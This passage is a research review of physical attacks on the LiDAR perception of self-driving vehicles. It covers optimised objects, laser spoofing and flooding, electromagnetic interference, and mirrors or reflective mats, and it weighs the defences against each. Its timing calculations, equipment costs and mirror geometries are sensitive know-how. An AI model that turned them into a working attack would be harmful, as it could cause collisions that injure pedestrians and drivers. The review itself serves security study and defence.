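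The attack describes each pedestrian in words, such as "a person standing and holding an umbrella above the head." It chooses from 7 verbs, 13 objects and 8 poses, which gives 728 combinations, although some make little sense. A text-to-3D model turns the description into a figure, a simulated LiDAR scans it, and the detector's confidence shows how well the description worked.

Like deleting a point, changing a word cannot be done gradually, as there is no small step from "umbrella" to "wheelchair." The attack instead gives each phrase a weight and feeds the model a weighted mixture of the phrases' numerical representations. The optimisation can then adjust the weights gradually, pushing them towards a single choice. After that, the attacker needs only the real objects and a person willing to copy the pose.

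In simulation, the optimised figures fooled PointRCNN 94.6% of the time. The average success rate across all six detectors was 87.7%, although the optimisation had used only PointRCNN. The figures transferred between detectors much better than the rooftop shapes did. An attempt succeeds if the detector draws no box or if its box overlaps the person by less than 0.1, so slightly displacing the box does not count.

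Li and colleagues also re-implemented the 2020 rooftop method and reported a 79.3% success rate on PointRCNN. The original paper reported 32.3% for the same detector, but that figure was for hiding cars and used a different definition of success, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether the reproduction succeeded.

Li and colleagues parked a vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR on a test field. One of the five participants carried the objects, which were not printed, and walked towards the vehicle in ten different poses. The attack's success rates against the six detectors ranged from 81.6% to 90.6%, and from 72.0% to 83.2% when the person moved sideways across the vehicle's view.

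This is the strongest physical result among the five studies because it involved real people, ordinary objects and several recent detectors. But the paper doesn't report how often the detectors missed the same person without the objects, or with objects chosen at random. It also lists results for 32 and 64 beams and for fast and slow speeds, although the set-up it describes has only a parked vehicle and a 128-beam sensor. The paper doesn't explain how these results were obtained, so they only weakly support the claim that the attack is robust to different sensors and speeds.

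The result may be more worrying as an ordinary safety failure than as an attack. Someone pushing a wheelchair or carrying a large box across the street has no reason to expect that this makes them harder to detect.

### Would a plain box do as well?

Covering a pedestrian's body works almost as well as the optimised attack. Li and colleagues placed plain cubes over different parts of simulated pedestrians and averaged the success rates over the six detectors. In a separate experiment, they used the text-to-3D model to generate figures from randomly chosen words.

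| What the attacker does | Average success rate, simulated |
|---|---|
| Covers the head with a cube | 52.3% |
| Covers the feet with a cube | 78.1% |
| Covers the torso with a cube | 80.4% |
| Chooses the words at random | 71.0% |
| Optimises the verb, object and pose | 87.7% |

The best cube and the optimised figure differ by 7 percentage points, but this gap is only a rough guide because they come from separate experiments. It suggests that most of the effect comes from hiding the person's outline. The random choice is the closer comparison because it uses the same generator, and optimisation adds about 17 percentage points to it. That gain is useful to an attacker, but one who can walk behind a large box doesn't need optimisation.

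The comparison gives a different result for objects that must go undetected while looking normal. A cube can't be used to hide a traffic cone, because the cube would then be the object in the road. Random dents and the unaltered 75 cm box rarely escaped detection, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the attack's success in these cases.

The benefit of optimising a rooftop object's shape varied between tests. On KITTI, an optimised shape usually hid the car better than a sphere or an unchanged couch, while on CARLA a sphere was often enough. None of these studies compares the result with putting a large crate or a tarpaulin over the car, which would change its outline much more. The covered car would still produce plenty of points. A detector might fail to label them as a car, but a self-driving vehicle could still treat them as an obstacle and brake.

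Some attacks do not optimise an object's shape. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zhu and colleagues that places reflective objects around the target to mislead the LiDAR system. Preparation is easier because the attacker can use existing objects, but the objects have to stay in suitable positions while the vehicle moves.

### Training detectors on strange shapes

If a detector misses cars with unusual cargo because its training data contains few examples, training it on more of them should help. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on scans in which randomly generated solid shapes sat on car roofs, then optimised a new object against the retrained detector, a test not applied to the point-cloud purifiers discussed earlier. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, and average precision on ordinary scans rose slightly, from 74.4 to 74.9.

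Adversarial training, which kept updating the rooftop shape while the detector learned, reduced the rate further to 10.8%. For the optimised couch, the rate fell from 68.6% to 5.6%. The canoe remained the most effective common object, at 18.7%. Average precision dropped by less than half a point. The simpler random shapes therefore gave most of the protection, and they don't require the defender to predict how the attacker will optimise the object.

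MSF-ADV was harder to stop. Cao and colleagues first tried four ways of filtering the inputs. The best, median smoothing, replaces each pixel or point with a median of its surroundings. It lowered the adversarial cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect. They did not redesign the attack to account for the filters, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

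They also retrained the camera network on attacked benches, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 69%. A brief version of adversarial training cut it only to 95%. Cao and colleagues could not retrain Apollo's LiDAR network because Baidu had not released its training data. In principle, making the camera network robust enough would be sufficient, since the attack fails if either sensor detects the object. But a cone with 2 cm dents is a subtler problem than a car with a metre-high object on its roof, and random shapes may be less useful as training examples for it.

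Li and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on KITTI-style labels for about 5,000 scans from the test field, but they don't say how many showed people carrying large objects. Retraining on such scans and then searching for new combinations would directly match Tu and colleagues' test. It would show whether the detectors missed pedestrians because of a gap in the training data or because the scans had too few usable points.

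## Can an attacker add or remove points by sending signals into the sensor?

Yes, by aiming lasers at LiDARs from the roadside, researchers have made them record nonexistent walls and miss real pedestrians. Unlike the shaped objects above, which had to stand in the scene and were measured accurately, a laser attack falsifies the measurement itself. How well it works depends heavily on the sensor. Placing a convincing phantom still seems to require an older LiDAR, but erasing objects also works on several recent models.

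### A false echo

A time-of-flight sensor turns arrival times into distances, and a basic one can't distinguish its own light from light from other sources. If it fires at a wall 20 m away, the real echo returns after about 133 ns. If a stronger pulse from an attacker reaches the receiver after 67 ns, the sensor records a surface at 10 m. Many spinning sensors keep only the strongest return by default, so the point on the wall disappears. The false pulse can also arrive after the real echo. If it arrives after 200 ns, the sensor records a point at 30 m, behind the wall. Each extra nanosecond of delay moves the false point 15 cm farther away.

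An attacker can't create a false point closer than their own device by responding to each pulse as it arrives. If the device is 15 m from the sensor, light takes 50 ns to reach it and another 50 ns to return, so even an instant response creates a point at 15 m. To create a point at 10 m, the device must send the false pulse 33 ns before the sensor's pulse arrives. The attacker must therefore predict when the sensor will fire, which researchers call synchronisation. This is possible with older spinning sensors because they repeat a fixed pattern, so a device that detects one pulse can calculate when the next ones will follow.

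The sensor assigns each echo to the direction it is scanning at that moment. Light from the attacker's device can enter the receiver even when the sensor is scanning slightly to one side of the device, so the false points can spread over a limited window of directions around it.

### Making a real object disappear

The attacker can also use false echoes to remove an object's points. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, made the false echoes appear extremely close to the sensor. Readings that close are unreliable, so the sensor or the driving software discards everything below a cutoff, usually less than a metre. The false echo replaces the real one and is then discarded, so the object has no points left. This still requires synchronisation, but less precision than creating a phantom object, because any distance below the cutoff works.

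Flooding needs no synchronisation with the sensor. The attacker sends pulses so rapidly that a false pulse is stronger than the real echo in almost every direction. The sensor then records an essentially random distance for each of those directions, which replaces the object's points with noise. A detector that finds no car-shaped group of points will usually draw no box, even though the noise doesn't look like an empty road.

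### From 200 points to 4,200

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces these attacks back to 2015, when an attack that relayed the sensor's own pulses added about 200 points but could not place them nearer than the attacker. The first synchronised attack, in 2017, could place points nearer but added only 10. By 2019, researchers could inject 60, and a white-box attack called Adv-LiDAR arranged them so that Apollo 2.5 falsely detected a nearby vehicle about 75% of the time.

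It was surprising that 60 points were enough, since a real car that close should have about 2,000. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Jiachen Sun and colleagues (2020) found that detectors learn to accept sparse cars because a car that is far away or mostly hidden behind another vehicle legitimately has only a few points. The three detectors they tested also accepted sparse cars close ahead with nothing in front of them, which are physically impossible.

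An attacker can therefore copy the points of a mostly hidden car and move them to the empty road ahead. With 60 points, this worked more than 80% of the time on all three detectors, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about them. By contrast, Sun and colleagues used Adv-LiDAR to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none fooled either of the other detectors.

They first measured what their equipment could do to a real Velodyne VLP-16, the older sensor that most early studies used, and found a limit of 200 points within a 10° window. They then tested patterns within this limit in software, on about 15,000 KITTI samples. For these tests, they assumed that a real attacker could place each point exactly where the pattern requires, which the physical experiments did not show.

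Defenders can check for the same physical impossibility. CARLO, a program that Sun and colleagues designed, looks for beams that seem to have passed through a solid car. It reduced the attacks' average success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector that makes more use of the view from the sensor's position reduced it to 2.3%.

These defences rely partly on the attacker having too few points to draw a whole car. *PLA-LiDAR*, a 2023 paper by Zizhi Jin and colleagues, raised the limit to 4,200 points per scan, about twice as many as a nearby car needs. In principle, an attacker could use them to draw a much more complete car, with fewer of the gaps that CARLO looks for. But Capraru, Lupu and colleagues report in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that the equipment weighed at least 20 kg and the attackers aimed by hand. In the road trials, both vehicles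 moved at about 5 km/h, 5 to 15 m apart.

Cao and colleagues automated the aiming for their removal attack, but again only at 5 km/h and at distances of up to 10 m. They removed at least 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of cases. It is less clear whether that hides the obstacle, because in a later experiment with a different sensor and detector, at least 95% of a pedestrian's points had to be removed. Cao and colleagues also widened the affected window to 45°, compared with 10° in Sun and colleagues' attack.

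Removal by displacement leaves a sector with no points, which a program can look for. Cao and colleagues proposed two checks. The first, which looks for suspicious shadows, caught 91.2% of attacks but also wrongly flagged 17.5% of normal cases, which would mean almost two false alarms a second if that rate applies to single scans. The second, based on horizontal angles, caught every attack in the test and had a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, or about one false alarm every eight minutes on the same assumption.

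### Nine sensors instead of one

Almost all of these results came from the VLP-16 or a similar older sensor. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested nine sensor models, three older and six newer, against detectors trained on five datasets. Many of the newer sensors have at least one of two features that manufacturers added to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs.

**Timing randomisation** varies when the sensor fires, so the attacker can't predict the next pulse and false points scatter in depth. If the firing time varies by 100 ns, for example, the points of a flat phantom wall spread over 15 m. This defeats both precise injection and Cao and colleagues' removal attack, which needs the false echoes to land below the cutoff. At least one newer sensor has no such cutoff anyway.

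**Pulse fingerprinting** gives the sensor's light a recognisable pattern. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but measurements show that two sensors fire two pulses for each point and vary the gap between them. The sensor apparently accepts an echo only if the gap matches, so it would reject a single false pulse.

Flooding works despite randomisation because it doesn't depend on timing. On newer sensors without fingerprinting, the study's flooding attack could remove about 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 m, enough to hide five cars. With fingerprinting, the success rate was only 2.1%. The attack can still succeed because, among so many false pulses, two will occasionally have the right gap by chance.

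A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but the extra pulses would add laser light, and eye-safety rules limit how much a sensor can emit. Dividing the same amount of light among more pulses shortens the sensor's range.

Newer sensors seem to have resisted injection. *MirrorDrift* (2026), a study of attacks with moving mirrors, states that nobody had yet demonstrated injecting a chosen pattern into a modern LiDAR with these protections. The much-cited phantom-car results therefore apply to sensors that fire on a predictable schedule.

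### A real car at 60 km/h

A more basic weakness of the tests published before 2025 is that the target barely moved relative to the attacker. The table shows the limits that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report for earlier work, with their own in the last row.

| Study | Longest range | Fastest relative speed | Injection or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 5 m | Stationary | Injection |
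| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | 15 m | 0 km/h (driving in parallel) | Both |
| Cao and colleagues, 2023 | 10 m | 5 km/h | Removal |
| *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* | 10 m | Stationary | Both |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | 110 m | 60 km/h | Both |

At 100 m, an attacker who aims 1° off misses the LiDAR by 1.7 m, and the sensor is too small in an ordinary camera image for software to find. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues located the sensor by its own light, which it must keep emitting to work, and their roadside system then tracked it automatically.

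They rented a private road and placed a pedestrian 10 m from the attacking device and, for safety, 2 m to the side of the lane. A human drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the pedestrian and device at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The attack started when the car was about 110 m from the device, and measurements began once the car was 70 m from the pedestrian and had reached the intended speed.

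The main test flooded a Livox Horizon, a newer sensor that the study does not list among its fingerprinted models, and used the manufacturer's own detector. Another test used the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, with the PointPillars detector from Apollo 6.0. For the AT128, Sato and colleagues designed a more concentrated flood that acts only while the sensor is scanning the object to be hidden. The attacker needs to know the scan's timing roughly, but not the exact firing times.

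These are the results at 60 km/h. The "no attack" columns show how often each detector missed the pedestrian anyway.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack succeeded | Horizon, missed with no attack | AT128, attack succeeded | AT128, missed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
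| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon test, the detector reliably found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 m without the attack, but almost never between 20 and 40 m with it. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a vehicle that first detected the pedestrian at 20 m would have no margin. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective.

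The AT128 result is much weaker at close range, where it matters most. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to 50% to their device sometimes failing to pick up the sensor's light. But if success means that the detector missed the pedestrian, then at 20 to 30 m the attack did no better than no attack, because PointPillars missed the pedestrian half the time anyway. Within 10 m, PointPillars missed the pedestrian more often without the attack. The test shows that the attack can make a moving car with a fingerprinted sensor miss a pedestrian at 40 to 70 m, where detection was otherwise good, but not whether it would have hidden the pedestrian from a detector that worked properly up close.

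Stationary tests suggest that fingerprinting was not the obstacle. In a window 20° wide and 16° high, the concentrated flood removed all of the AT128's points and 96% of those from another fingerprinted sensor, the Hesai XT32. With the XT32 under attack, PointPillars missed a real car 12 m away in 98% of cases over 15 seconds. When the researchers widened the window to 60°, the XT32 lost only 38% of its points. A third fingerprinted sensor, the Livox Mid-360, failed even against the ordinary flood, so fingerprinting doesn't guarantee much protection.

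The ordinary flood also comes closest to solving the parked-car problem from the beginning, where the attack has to last about 29 scans as a vehicle approaches at 50 km/h. At that speed, it hid the pedestrian from the Horizon's detector 100% of the time from 70 m down to 20 m, and 97% between 20 and 10 m. A tracker would have very few detections to build a track from. A parked car is wider than a pedestrian, but even at 10 m its rear takes up only about 12° of the view.

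**Adding points at speed** was possible only with an older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-32c, which has a fixed firing pattern. Sato and colleagues injected a false wall at a fixed place on the road while the car approached at 60 km/h. The sensor recorded an average of 248 false points at 50 to 60 m, 1,016 at 20 to 30 m and 410 within 10 m. The paper's headline figure of over 1,000 therefore applies only to the 20 to 30 m stretch. Sato and colleagues argue that the attack would force a vehicle to brake hard, but a human was driving and the test only counted points.

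### A vehicle that drove itself

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle under the control of the Autoware.ai driving system. The outcomes were clear:

- With no attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under the flooding attack, it drove into the mock car.
- With no attack, the vehicle drove down an empty road at 15 km/h. When the researchers injected a wall, it stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

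The researchers ran the removal test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, and the test road limited the injection test to 15 km/h. The vehicle carried the older VLP-32c. Its detector grouped nearby points into objects without a neural network, so the removal attack did not rely on a quirk of a trained model. The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers repeated either test.

No single experiment combined high speed, a newer sensor and automated driving. The 60 km/h tests measured detection while a human drove, and the Autoware tests showed that false scans can cause a collision or a needless stop at low speed. Sato and colleagues consider the same consequences very likely at high speed. This is a reasonable inference for removal attacks, since aiming did not become less reliable as the car went faster, but a commercial vehicle might have defences that Autoware.ai lacks. Sato and colleagues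 informed companies that develop such vehicles before publishing.

The road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the LiDAR's height in advance, so their device only had to turn horizontally. On a hill, or with a sensor at an unexpected height, it would also have to turn vertically to track the vehicle. Sato and colleagues think this is feasible because earlier systems did it at low speeds, but they didn't test it.

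### Radio waves instead of light

A LiDAR also contains wires and circuits that can pick up electromagnetic signals. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used this on five commercial sensors. The first author also led *PLA-LiDAR*. They produced four effects, though not all of them on every sensor:

- Interference in the receiving circuit shifted measured distances by up to 10 cm.
- Signals shaped to resemble echoes added false points.
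- Interference with the receiving circuit or with internal monitors, such as temperature sensors, made points disappear. A LiDAR that seems to have a fault may treat its own measurements as invalid.
- Interference with the part that tracks the scanning motion shut the sensor down. It stayed off after the attack ended, until someone restarted it.

Their electromagnetic attack injected more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the best laser attack at the same rotation speed. Capraru and colleagues report a higher laser figure of 4,200 for *PLA-LiDAR*, perhaps because the sensor was turning at a different speed, but that is still far fewer than the electromagnetic attack injected.

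The fault-based effects could also avoid the protections described above, because timing randomisation and fingerprinting check only incoming light, not internal signals such as a false temperature reading. Better shielding would be a more direct remedy, although the sensors in the study had already passed standard tests for electromagnetic interference.

The attack's main weakness is its short range. Jin and colleagues hid an object from 5 m away, a distance a vehicle at 60 km/h covers in 0.3 seconds. They ran some trials with moving targets, but the range fits their scenarios of following a car or waiting beside a red light better than a fast approach. The attacker doesn't have to aim precisely, but does have to know the sensor's model and should have a similar sensor to test beforehand, because each model is vulnerable in different ways.

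### Rain helps the attacker in some ways

Rain weakens real echoes, which cross it twice. In the formula that Capraru and colleagues use, the strength of an echo falls by an extra factor of

exp(−2 · 0.01 · R^0.6 · z),

where R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and z is the distance in metres. In heavy rain of 30 mm an hour, an echo from 20 m away keeps only about 5% of its strength in dry air. An attacker's pulse from the same distance crosses the rain once and would keep about 21%. Rain still makes it harder to detect the sensor's pulses and synchronise with them, and Capraru and colleagues conclude that it greatly reduces the attacker's range. But their formula for this range keeps the round-trip loss, even though they argue that the light makes a single trip, so it probably overstates the reduction.

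A phantom can also be made with fewer points than the 60 that Sun and colleagues used. Capraru and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-placed points, found by a genetic algorithm, can produce a confident detection of a car in rain. Each point still has to land where the algorithm put it, so on a sensor with timing randomisation, placing 20 points would be as difficult as placing 200.

Rain is probably a greater problem for the defences. In heavy rain, the number of ground points beyond 12 m falls by more than 90%, because the wet road reflects the beams away from the sensor. The gap this leaves looks like the shadow of a solid object, so a check for shadows accepts phantoms more easily. CARLO also has trouble because it needs points behind the phantom to show that beams passed through it. With 20 or fewer injected points, it usually found none. Programs that compare successive scans must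 also allow for natural variation, since a car 13 m away may produce 100 points in moderate rain and 50 in a downpour.

### Recovering a flooded scan

The simplest response to flooding is to recognise it. A sector full of random points looks nothing like a street, and Sato and colleagues think a program could easily tell the difference and make the vehicle slow down. Slowing down wouldn't reveal the pedestrian, and an attacker could exploit it to obstruct traffic, but it is less dangerous than driving on because the detector found nothing.

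Ordinary cleaning can't restore the missing object. Outlier removal, which worked well on edited ModelNet40 files, deletes some of the noise, but the object's real points are already missing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the light that the sensor received before it chose a single echo.

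For each direction, the receiver measures how the light's strength changes over time. This record is called the full waveform. The sensor normally converts one peak to a distance and discards the rest. During a flood, that peak is a false pulse, but the weaker real echo is often still in the waveform.

Many newer sensors also receive light from several directions at once, which helps to separate false pulses from real echoes. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same time, while real echoes arrive at different times because the surfaces are at different distances. Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to mark and remove the attacker's pulses, after which the sensor can repeat peak detection on the remaining signal.

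They trained it only on simulated floods. On simulated attacks based on the nuScenes driving dataset, PointPillars scored 69.9 without an attack, 0 under attack and about 65 after recovery. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms instead left the score at 4.1 or lower, because some false pulses remained and the real echoes became weaker.

Yoshida and colleagues also tested the system on a near-production LiDAR that they had developed with a manufacturer to output full waveforms. With the best of three detectors, the system recovered 92% of the vehicles that a real flooding attack had erased in stationary scenes, and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. The stationary result is more convincing because they could compare it with attack-free scans of the same scene.

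Current vehicles can't simply install PULSAR-Net, because most sensors discard the waveform it needs. The network processes about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for driving, but that speed was measured on a high-end graphics card. The tests didn't include an attacker who knows about the network and tries to defeat it. Such an attacker couldn't easily send different pulses to each receiver, but might overload them all with light, leaving no real echo to recover. Yoshida and colleagues did add random timing variations to the simulated floods, which should help against less regular attacks.

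### What the attacker still has to manage

Cost is no longer much of a barrier, but skill is a bigger one. The components of Sato and colleagues' system cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop cost another $11,400. The researchers expect cheaper devices to replace the most expensive instrument. A team of specialists in sensors and vehicle security built the system, which combines optics, fast electronics and automatic tracking. Someone copying a published design would have less to work out, but would still have to make everything work together on a moving target.

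*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious code inside LiDARs, describes spoofing as requiring precise aiming, tight synchronisation and continuous interaction with the sensor. That is a fair description of injection, but the tests at 60 km/h show that ordinary flooding doesn't need synchronisation and that automatic tracking can handle the aiming, at least on a straight road. The *ATLAS* benchmark understates the difficulty when it describes a roadside attacker as practical and reliant only on publicly available scan patterns, because a published pattern doesn't help much when the firing times are random.

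All laser attacks need a clear line of sight to the sensor for as long as the effect must last. A passing truck, a bend or a crest in the road would interrupt the beam, and the real points would return in the next scan. The attacker also has to bring equipment to the roadside and leave it there while the target vehicle approaches. People can see the device even though the beam is invisible, and a vehicle that records its raw scans would keep evidence of a flood from that direction.

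## Can mirrors, mats or tape corrupt a scan?

Mirrors and mats can corrupt a scan, and unlike the lasers above, they need no power, no aiming at the vehicle and nobody at the roadside during the attack. A mirror redirects the sensor's own light, which can make the vehicle stop for a car that isn't there or fail to record a real obstacle. A reflective mat leaves a hole in the scanned road that some detectors mistake for a car. Much less is known about tape, which the attacker has to stick onto the sensor.

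### One mirror, two errors

Suppose a mirror stands 5 m from the sensor and faces a parked van 4 m away from the mirror. A pulse travels 5 m to the mirror and 4 m on to the van, then returns the same way. The round trip takes 60 ns, which corresponds to a distance of 9 m. The sensor can't detect that the light changed direction, so it places the point 9 m away in the direction in which it fired, which is 4 m behind the mirror. The same error affects neighbouring pulses, and the resulting points form a mirror image of the van in an empty spot.

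Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m behind the mirror. No light gets through, so the scan contains no points from the pedestrian. The scan has a gap there if the mirror reflects the light into the sky, or shows road points if the light hits the road. With an upright mirror on flat ground, these road points look quite natural because the mirror image of a flat road is another flat road at the same height.

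The attacker has to know the road layout, the vehicle's likely path and roughly where the sensor sits. These attacks don't involve the detector, so unlike the shaped objects described earlier, they don't need to be optimised against a model. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting don't help against them, because the returning light is the sensor's own.

### A cone disappears and a car appears

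Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both errors outdoors with a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof of a car.

**Removal.** They put a 50 cm traffic cone 4 m in front of the parked car and a 60 by 40 cm mirror between the two. They tried four mirror angles from 0° to 45°, with two runs of about 100 scans each, and the cone was missing from the scan at every angle. Autoware's map of occupied space marked the spot as free. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but it would have shown up as an obstacle itself.

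The car stood still in these trials, so they don't show whether the cone would stay hidden during an approach. Larger objects also need larger mirrors. To hide the parked car in the earlier example from a vehicle 50 m away, a mirror placed 10 m in front of the parked car would have to be about 1.7 m wide. It would also stand in the lane, where other drivers would almost certainly see it.

**Addition.** To create the phantom, Yahia and colleagues mounted up to six 30 cm mirror tiles on a white board at the corner of a junction. The tiles reflected the side of the car back to its sensor. The mirrors cost about $60 in total. The car approached at 8 km/h, and Autoware drove it in the final tests.

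The table shows the results with six tiles. The distances come from a formula that Yahia and colleagues fitted to their recordings. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues later labeled the same recordings by hand for *MirrorGuard* (2026), and the point counts are averages from those labels.

| Mirror angle | Distance to the mirror when the phantom appears | Phantom points per scan | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
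| 30° | 1.1 to 4.1 m | 250 | Stopped abruptly in the middle of the turn |
| 45° | 3.2 to 6.2 m | 104 | Stopped early in the turn |
| 60° | 5.3 to 8.3 m | 37 | Stopped before the turn |

Yahia and colleagues describe the 60° phantom as the most persistent, but their formula gives a stretch of about 3 m at every angle. They report that the car stopped in every successful attack but don't say how many attempts failed. They didn't let Autoware drive towards the hidden cone, so the driving results cover only phantoms.

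With two tiles, Autoware's detector, CenterPoint, labelled the phantom "unknown". With four it reported a car at 65% confidence, and with six at 74%. But when Bouferroum and colleagues ran CenterPoint on all 216 recorded scans that contained a phantom, it reported a car in only 13, and PointPillars did so in 4. A simpler program that just groups nearby points detected the phantom more often. With the six-tile board, it put an obstacle in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans. Autoware stops for any obstacle in its path, so the phantom can stop the car without being classified as a vehicle.

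### The phantom doesn't last long

Yahia and colleagues also simulated the attack in CARLA by simply adding a ball of points where the fitted formulas predicted a phantom. The lead car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car following it hit it. This happened with all three mirror set-ups they list.

Bouferroum and colleagues built a more realistic version that calculates each reflected beam and deletes the points the mirror would block. Autoware stopped in all ten drives at 45° and all ten at 60°. It never stopped when they kept the board but switched off the reflection, so the reflection caused the stops. At 45°, the median stop lasted only 0.88 seconds, but that was long enough for a following car with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds to hit the first car in all five drives that included one.

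Higher speeds make the attack harder. On a simulated straight road, the phantom appeared in 5 to 8 scans at 20 km/h, 4 or 5 at 30 km/h, and sometimes only 3 at 35 km/h. The phantoms that Autoware's tracker reported on this road were also at least 5.9 m to the side of the vehicle's path. A fixed mirror therefore looks best suited to a slow turn, where the vehicle is close to the mirror and the phantom can appear in the vehicle's path.

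**Would anyone notice?** Six tiles are about the size of a large poster, and mirrors are common enough at junctions that a passer-by might ignore them. Yahia and colleagues suggest hiding them in a construction sign or roadside art, but they didn't ask anyone whether the mirrors looked suspicious. In their thermal images, the mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool rectangle on the warm road, and the phantom had no heat of its own. This contrast may disappear in hot weather. A remote operator with a camera feed should see that the lane is empty, though probably only after the vehicle has stopped.

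### Checking for a single reflection

Existing checks for laser spoofing don't work well on mirrors. CARLO, for example, missed all 191 recorded phantoms that Bouferroum and colleagues tested with a tightly drawn box. Their own program, MirrorGuard, looks for groups of points that fit a single reflection in a flat mirror. It relies on three consequences of the geometry:

- The sensor can see the phantom only through the mirror, so the line from the sensor to each phantom point must cross the mirror's surface.
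- The mirror is opaque, so a point behind it can't be a direct measurement.
- The light hits the mirror twice, which makes the phantom dimmer. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, only ρ² remains.

MirrorGuard first searches each scan for flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors. It then looks for dark clusters behind them and normally deletes any that persist for at least four scans. During this check, it holds back the points in suspicious directions and passes on the rest, usually about 95% of the scan.

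On the nine recordings of the real attack, MirrorGuard deleted 96.3% of the phantom's points, and 98.3% of the points it deleted were false. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points. In the simulated drives described above, Autoware no longer stopped and the following car no longer crashed.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks from these numbers. All nine recordings come from one site and one sensor, and three of the researchers had also worked on the original attack. On two public recordings of ordinary city driving, MirrorGuard deleted nothing in the vehicle's path and only a few dark objects beside it. But these two recordings together have 459 scans, or under a minute of driving at ten scans a second. Glass buildings and wet roads also produce mirror images, and nobody has tested MirrorGuard on them systematically.

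Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every setting of the defence. Such an attacker could choose a brighter object to reflect. The recorded phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light would return 81% after two reflections, so most of this darkness probably comes from the reflected car rather than the mirror. When they made the phantoms about twice as bright, MirrorGuard deleted 89.3% of the phantoms' points. Without the darkness test, it deleted 89.2% of the points regardless of brightness.

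There are also costs and gaps:

- Points that MirrorGuard holds back reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the others. At 20 km/h, the vehicle travels about 4 m in 0.73 seconds. If a real pedestrian stands in a suspicious direction, the warning comes late.
- At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in two simulated drives because it appeared in only three scans.
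- Hidden objects are outside its scope. Even if it deleted the false road behind a mirror, the cone's points would still be missing.
- It doesn't cover curved or moving mirrors, such as those that *MirrorDrift* uses to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position.

### A hole in the road that looks like a car

A mirror lying flat on the road reflects most of the sensor's light away from it, so the scan has a hole where the road should be. Solid objects also leave holes behind them, and detectors can learn to associate these holes with cars. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes Shadow Hack, an attack based on this idea.

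They found a likely reason in KITTI's training data. Its labellers could also see camera images, so they drew boxes around cars that the LiDAR had barely measured. Of 28,242 car labels, 332 contain no points, and about 10% contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels may learn that an empty patch of road with the right outline is a car.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested many shapes in simulation and, from those that fooled PointPillars most often, chose the smallest. It is almost a rectangle, 5 m long and 1.4 to 1.6 m wide. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector's internals, but does need either a similar model to test shapes on or the published size.

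A follow-up test compared three materials on five real LiDARs. Mirror sheet removed an average of 96.5% to 99.8% of the road points, depending on the sensor. Infrared-blocking window film worked well on some sensors but often removed less than half of the points on one. Infrared-absorbing cloth worked on the old VLP-16 but hardly at all on three of the others.

In the first simulated scene, PointPillars detected an object in every scan when the mat was 11 to 21 m away, and SECOND did so in almost every scan from 8 to 23 m. PointRCNN never did, because it builds its boxes from points it has already classified as part of an object, and a hole contains no points. With a real mirror sheet on a real road, PointPillars detected an object in 100% of cases at 10 m and 98% at 15 m, and SECOND did so in 98% at 10 m.

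These rates are high, but they apply to detectors trained on KITTI. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that detectors trained on other datasets, with less strict rules for labelling hidden cars, may be less vulnerable. The simulations also counted any box with a confidence above 0.1, so some of the false cars might not pass a stricter threshold, such as the 0.35 that Bouferroum and colleagues required for their mirror phantoms.

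At speed, the phantom also appears only briefly, since a vehicle at 50 km/h covers the stretch from 21 to 11 m in 0.7 seconds, or about seven scans. In the simulation the phantom was gone by 9 m, because the sensor could no longer detect the ground that close to the vehicle. The phantom might therefore disappear before a vehicle that braked at 21 m had stopped, although a sudden slowdown can still be dangerous with traffic behind.

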